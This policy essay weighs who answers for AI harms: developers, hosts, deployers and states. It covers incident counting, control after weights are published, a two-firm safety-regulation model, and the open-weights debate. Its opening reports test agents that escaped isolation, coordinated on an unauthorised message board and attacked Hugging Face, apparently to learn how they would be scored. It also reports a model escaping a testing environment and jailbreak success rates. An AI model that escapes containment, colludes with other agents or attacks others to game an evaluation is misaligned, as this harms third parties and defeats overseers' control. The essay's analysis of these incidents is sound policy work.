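The best-documented recent incident began inside a leading developer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

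No measure of outside use would have predicted this incident, because the model had no customers and the harm came from how OpenAI had set up the test. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so the incident supports ranking either developers or deployers, as long as the ranking covers internal use.

METR could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because the agents had run at one company that kept records. If a stranger had run the same number of agents on rented computers, Hugging Face might have known only that someone had attacked it. The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer can cause this kind of harm, but it doesn't show that others are less likely to cause it.

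Models with public weights can also escape from test environments. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a British government testing environment, according to the US company Frontier Security. The article also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have had similar breaches. Because anyone can run Kimi K3, such a breach could happen wherever someone tests it carelessly.

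### Misuse of hosted models

Developers also publish reports on customers who misuse their hosted models. Saxe cites two from Anthropic in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, both on cases where people used Anthropic's model to carry out much of the hacking. Anthropic called one of these cases the first AI-coordinated espionage campaign.

These reports show that monitoring does not keep all serious attackers away from hosted models, but they don't measure how common such attacks are, because each developer decides which cases to investigate and publish. A developer that looks hard for misuse and describes what it finds will appear more dangerous than one that does neither. If regulators ranked developers by reported misuse, every developer would have a reason to stop looking for it.

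### Misuse of downloaded models

For downloaded models, most of the public evidence from 2026 concerns what the models could do, not what people have done with them. GLM-5.3 is the most closely studied:

- In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attempts failed against Anthropic's protected models.
- The security company Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
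- Japan's AI Safety Institute measured more than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that it could produce working attacks on a popular web browser for about $1,000 each.

Open-weight models vary in how readily they help with dangerous tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than US models did, but might be harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

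Controlled tests can exaggerate or understate the danger. A simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one, but AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. None of these tests can show how many criminals have downloaded a model, or whether they would otherwise have used a hosted one.

Sexual images are an exception because the harm is often visible. Casper and colleagues found that modified image generators are the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so much of this danger lies outside the leading developers. But the Grok case involved similar harm from a hosted model.

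### Harm that deployers cause

Deployers' mistakes are harder to find in the records. If a hospital's prescribing system confuses two drugs, the hospital may report a medication error without mentioning AI, or name its software supplier without knowing which model the supplier used. Company reports seldom mention particular AI risks, so they will not supply the missing information.

A useful incident record would name the developer, the deployer and whoever ran the model, and note whether anyone had modified the model. An entry listing only "Grok" could count against the model, the chatbot or the social network. A count of incidents by developer would then include some of the deployers' mistakes, and a count by deployer could include some of the developers' mistakes.

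### Correcting for misuse that nobody records

Because people can run downloaded models beyond anyone's monitoring, as AISI notes, a simple count of incidents will make hosted models look worse than they are in comparison. The correction is easy to write down:

actual hosted cases ÷ actual downloaded cases = (recorded hosted cases ÷ recorded downloaded cases) × (share of downloaded cases recorded ÷ share of hosted cases recorded)

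Suppose a database contains 80 cases of misuse involving hosted models and 10 involving downloaded ones. If developers and investigators record 40% of hosted cases, the true number of hosted cases is 200. The true number of downloaded cases depends on how many go unrecorded.

| Share of downloaded cases recorded | Estimated downloaded cases | Estimated hosted cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 200 |
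| 5% | 200 | 200 |
| 2% | 500 | 200 |

The same 90 records could mean that hosted models account for twice as many cases as downloaded ones, or for less than half as many, depending on how likely each kind of case is to enter the database. The true numbers would be equal if a hosted case were eight times as likely to be recorded as a downloaded one. Nobody knows the real shares, so recorded incidents cannot show whether most misuse involves hosted or downloaded models.

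Cases involving hosted and downloaded models may also not be comparable. The developer of a hosted model often notices misuse while it is happening and closes the account, so some of those cases are failed attempts. Most cases involving downloaded models come to light only after someone has been harmed. Counting each case as one incident would make hosted models look more harmful than they are, even after correcting for unrecorded cases.

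Investigators could estimate the number of unrecorded cases by comparing two independent lists. If the police know of 50 cases and a victims' charity knows of 40, with 10 on both lists, the charity has found a fifth of the police's cases. Its 40 cases are therefore probably about a fifth of the total, which would be about 200. This method could work for sexual images, since victims often learn of them and report them. It would work badly for hacking, because the victim usually cannot tell whether the attacker used an AI model, let alone whose computer it ran on.

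## Who can still reduce the risk after release

A bank can lower its risk score by selling assets or giving up a line of business. A developer, however, can reduce the harm its model might cause only while it controls the model, and publishing the weights ends most of that control. Other parties can still act after release, but each can reach only some of the copies.

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names and can also build attacks on other people's software. Nearly every user would want the drug mistake fixed, but some people would download the model because it can build attacks.

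### From the developer to the state

In the weeks before it publishes the weights, the developer can still make changes that affect every future copy of the model. It can retrain the model on more medical text, remove material about cyberattacks from the training data, let outsiders test the model, or decide to offer it only as a hosted service. If it does publish the weights, the released model will contain any hazard that its tests missed.

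A developer that regrets releasing a model has very little time to withdraw it before others copy it. In 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then several people had re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

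After a model is published, a hosting site can delete its files, which mainly stops people who would not look far for another copy. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Users organised to save the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models mentioned in the article after receiving their addresses. The payment companies had more effect on Civitai than the models' critics did, although they neither built nor hosted any of the models.

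A cloud company that serves the model has more control, at least over its own customers. It can switch them all to a version without the drug mistake, block requests for help with attacks, and close accounts. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that companies providing access to models may be able to prevent misuse at the lowest cost, because they can see account details, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator could. But a customer who loses an account can go to another cloud company or run a downloaded copy.

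A downstream developer can correct its own derivative. If a software firm has adapted the model to write prescriptions, it can train out the drug mistake and send the new version to its customers. This does not correct other firms' derivatives. If the original developer later publishes a better base model, the software firm may have to repeat its fine-tuning before its customers benefit.

The deployer can limit the damage without correcting the model. A hospital, for example, can have pharmacists approve prescriptions, record what the model does, and make its actions reversible. If someone else uses a copy of the model to build attacks, the hospital can only defend itself as it would against any other hacker.

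A government can require tests before a model is released, or forbid the release. After release, it can still stop its own agencies from buying the model, restrict companies that serve it, and prosecute people who misuse it. Stopping downloads is much harder. Stout explains that if the United States put a foreign developer on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, Americans could still download the developer's models. The export rules generally do not cover freely published software. A ban under the president's emergency economic powers would conflict with an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

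Even an enforceable ban on a model might not stop the people most likely to use it for attacks. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering whether to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dario Amodei replied in a statement from Anthropic that such a ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

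| Who acts | What the action achieves | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before publication | Removes or weakens a hazard in every copy | Hazards that its tests miss |
| Hosting site | Makes the files harder to find | Downloaded copies and uploads elsewhere |
| Company serving the model | Corrects mistakes and stops misuse among its customers | Other providers and private copies |
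| Downstream developer | Corrects its own derivative | The original model and other derivatives |
| Deployer | Limits the damage its own system can do | Everyone else's use |
| State, after publication | Restricts sales and services, and punishes misuse it discovers | Copies held by people it cannot identify or reach |

If the developer had hosted the model instead, it could have corrected the drug mistake for every user at once or withdrawn the model. In June 2026 a US order required Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check nationality in real time, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* A few weeks later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, and after that no order to Moonshot could have cut off every user.

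A host cannot fully prevent others from distilling its model. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account.

### A minimum for one firm or for both

Since several parties can reduce the risk, a regulator has to decide which of them to put under a duty. It may seem sensible to choose the firm closest to the user, which knows most about how people will use the product. But Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show with a mathematical model that this can make the product less safe. The journal PNAS has since published the paper. (Laufer and Kleinberg also worked on the map of Hugging Face's model families.)

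The model has two firms, a developer of general-purpose AI and a downstream firm that adapts the developer's technology for a particular market. In its simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The developer raises it to β₀, and the downstream firm then raises it to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × β₁. The developer gets a share δ of the revenue and the downstream firm gets the rest. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

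developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

downstream firm's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The regulator moves first. It can set a minimum for β₀, which binds the developer, a minimum for β₁, which binds the downstream firm, or both. The firms then agree how to share revenue, the developer invests, and the downstream firm invests last. If either firm walks away, both get nothing.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms share revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to the finished product's safety level, for a total of 0.50, because adding any more would cost the firm more than its half of the extra revenue.

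Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is below the level the product already reaches. The developer knows that the downstream firm must now reach 0.49 even if it has to start from zero, so the developer invests nothing and still collects half the revenue. The downstream firm does all the work for a very small profit and stops at 0.49, so the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

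The table applies the same equations to other minimums.

| Minimum | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream firm 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Downstream firm 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
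| Developer 0.5, downstream firm 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, a minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the downstream firm makes the product less safe. At 0.38, for example, final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest. A minimum above 0.5 makes the product safer but leaves the downstream firm with no profit.

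Setting minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the downstream firm doubles safety and leaves both firms better off than without regulation. Without regulation, the downstream firm could not credibly promise to add 0.5, because once the developer had invested 0.5, the downstream firm would earn more by adding only 0.25, and the developer would expect that.

In the paper's own version of the 0.49 example, the firms can also renegotiate their shares. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and provides half of the safety, but the product still ends up at 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also simulated almost 50,000 versions of a game in which firms invest in performance as well as safety, and found that weak rules can do harm and that rules can benefit both firms.

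These results apply best to two firms with a contract, such as a developer and a company that builds medical software on its hosted model. They apply less well to a published model, because its developer may get little or nothing from downstream revenue. If the developer's share is 10% instead of 50%, the range of harmful minimums shrinks to between 0.475 and 0.5. If the share is zero, the range disappears, but only because the developer had no reason to invest in safety to begin with. Real developers also care about their reputation and the law, which the equations leave out.

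Other assumptions in the model also fail for anonymous downloaders. The model's downstream firm can add safety but not remove it, whereas a downloader can strip out safeguards. The model also assumes that safer products earn more and that regulators can punish anyone who falls short of the minimum. But someone who wants help with an attack gains from less safety and does not tell regulators what they are doing. A safety minimum for downstream firms therefore has no effect on that person, and one for the developer helps only as far as the safeguards survive tampering.

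### When nobody has control

Laufer and colleagues study how firms respond to each other's duties. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the website software Drupal, addresses which duties are fair and proposes that each party answer for the decisions it controls. Developers would answer for testing and the decision to release, hosting sites for showing where a model came from and checking its files, product builders for what their systems are allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse. For example, a model may write a command that deletes part of a database, but the product builder decides whether the command can run without a person's approval.

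Road safety works in a similar way. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, and drivers need licences. In many US states, a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

The principle works well for the drug mistake. The developer should have tested the model on medical questions if it recommended the model for medicine, the software firm should have tested its prescribing product, and the hospital should have kept a pharmacist involved. All three could have prevented the harm, and the software firm and the hospital still can.

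The rule that whoever controls a model is responsible for it is harder to apply to five people who use a downloaded model to plan a biological attack. They are responsible, but that only helps a court decide whom to punish. Nobody else can change or withdraw their copy. The developer was probably the last party that could have kept the model from them, and it lost that ability when it published the weights.

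The essay accepts that publication may be the last moment of meaningful control, but it would let governments block a release only if two conditions are clearly met. The release must make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other tools already do, and blocking it must meaningfully reduce the danger, not just send people to another country's model. The essay reports no public evidence, as of July 2026, that any open-weight model met the first condition, but expects that one eventually will.

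Blocking a release might fail the second question even if the model is very dangerous, because another developer may publish a similar model within months. The first developer's decision would then not have stopped the ability from spreading.

Control on the day of publication also depends on what the developer could know. Suppose a developer tests a model carefully, finds nothing alarming and releases it, but a year later outsiders discover a cheap way to make the model much better at designing viruses. The decision to release was reasonable, and the developer no longer controls the model. It could warn people and test its next model for the same problem, but a duty to prevent misuse of the old one would be hard to justify.

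The principle also has to cover control that a party has given away. Otherwise a developer could escape responsibility by publishing a dangerous model and pointing out that it can no longer reduce the risk.

### Whom existing duties bind

Existing rules often put duties on parties with little control over a model's release. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills from 20 jurisdictions with no frontier developer, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. It looks for duties to assess risks to a whole system, sector or society.

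Public authorities bear the duty in 46% of the provisions identified. Providers bear it in almost as many, but deployers bear it in only three provisions. The United Kingdom accounts for about a third of the duties on authorities, so the overall percentage is a poor guide to a typical country.

None of the duties on authorities applies specifically before release, and fewer than a third of all the provisions apply to a model at that stage. Many of the authorities' duties are to keep risk registers or monitor the market. This may help a government prepare for an attack or warn hospitals about a flaw, but it comes after the developer has given up most of its control. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions require anyone to share an assessment with a named authority.

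Only the EU and South Korea have binding duties in force for providers across the economy. South Korea's law covers a broad category of AI businesses that includes developers and deployers. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would put duties on providers, but none had passed by the end of July 2026. Elsewhere, binding duties tend to follow older rules. In Brazil, for example, one resolution covers courts that adopt AI and another covers people who distribute synthetic campaign material.

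Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so these counts do not represent the world, and they do not measure how strict the provisions are. The survey leaves out the United States and China, where most leading developers are, so it does not cover the three US state laws. Deployers may have more duties than the survey suggests, because it does not count assessments of risks to individual people, such as a patient or a job applicant.

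### What a score would reward

Because a published model is so hard to control, the score may mainly affect whether developers publish their models. Suppose a developer's hosted model accounts for 4% of all AI use. If the developer published the weights, many customers would switch to cheaper copies, and its hosted service would fall to 1% of all use. New users would also download the model, so copies run by other people would account for 6%. The table gives the developer's score in basis points, as in the bank ranking.

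| What regulators count | Score if the model stays hosted | Score if the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted use only | 400 | 100 |
| All use, including copies and derivatives | 400 | 700 |

If the cutoff were 130, as it is for banks, and regulators counted only hosted use, publishing the model would take the developer off the list. The developer would no longer have the extra duties, but it would also have given up the control it needed to carry them out. If regulators counted all use, publishing would raise its score by 300, and the developer could do very little to lower it. Even if it stopped working on AI, it would keep most of those points for as long as people ran the copies.

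It may be desirable for a developer to hesitate before publishing a model that can build attacks, but a score based on use gives it the same reason to withhold a harmless translation model that people would use just as widely. Neither rule counts a developer's internal use of an unreleased model, so a developer that neither hosts nor publishes its most dangerous model could score zero under both.

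A score's effect on developers' decisions depends on the duties that come with it. Migueis and Peirce found only limited evidence that banks hold back when they are close to a higher surcharge. That evidence may be a poor guide, because a developer's decision to publish is more all-or-nothing than a bank's decision to grow a little more slowly. A score would also discourage only developers that fear the regulator, so users might switch to Chinese models.

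### The argument for publishing anyway

Supporters of open weights think that discouraging publication would also create risks. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that the benefits to competition, research and resilience still justify publication.

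Open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and make it easier for customers to leave a supplier. Stout adds that banning open-weight models would protect a few American companies from competition. A score that counted all downstream use could have a similar but weaker effect if it led smaller developers to keep their models private.

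Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie proposal and now works at OpenAI, objects that open-weight models discourage investment in better ones. Stout replies with the example of Linux, a free operating system that copies many functions of Windows but became the basis for Android and much of the cloud computing business. The example is more encouraging for companies that sell services built on models than for a developer that must recover the cost of training one.

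Microsoft's letter argues that publishing weights lets many more people examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. But when outsiders find a weakness in a published model, the fix reaches only those who choose to install it, and attackers can read about the weakness too. Anthropic's statement disputes the letter's assumption that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and suggests testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

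The best evidence on resilience comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The company first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. The model helped the company work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending stolen passwords to another company.

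Hugging Face's business depends on sharing models, and this is only one incident. Hosted providers could also have solved the problem by giving trusted defenders less restricted access. Hugging Face writes that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Still, a company under attack may not have time to apply for special access, so having a capable model ready on its own computers was an advantage.

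That advantage may not extend to biology, because, as Amodei also warns, developing and distributing a defence against a new virus could take years.

The letter also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The bank score covers this kind of risk in its substitutability category. If 12 companies serve the same published model, a hospital can switch to another provider when one goes down, so the model should score lower on substitutability than an equally popular model with only one provider. Switching would not avoid the drug mistake, though, because all 12 providers would share it.
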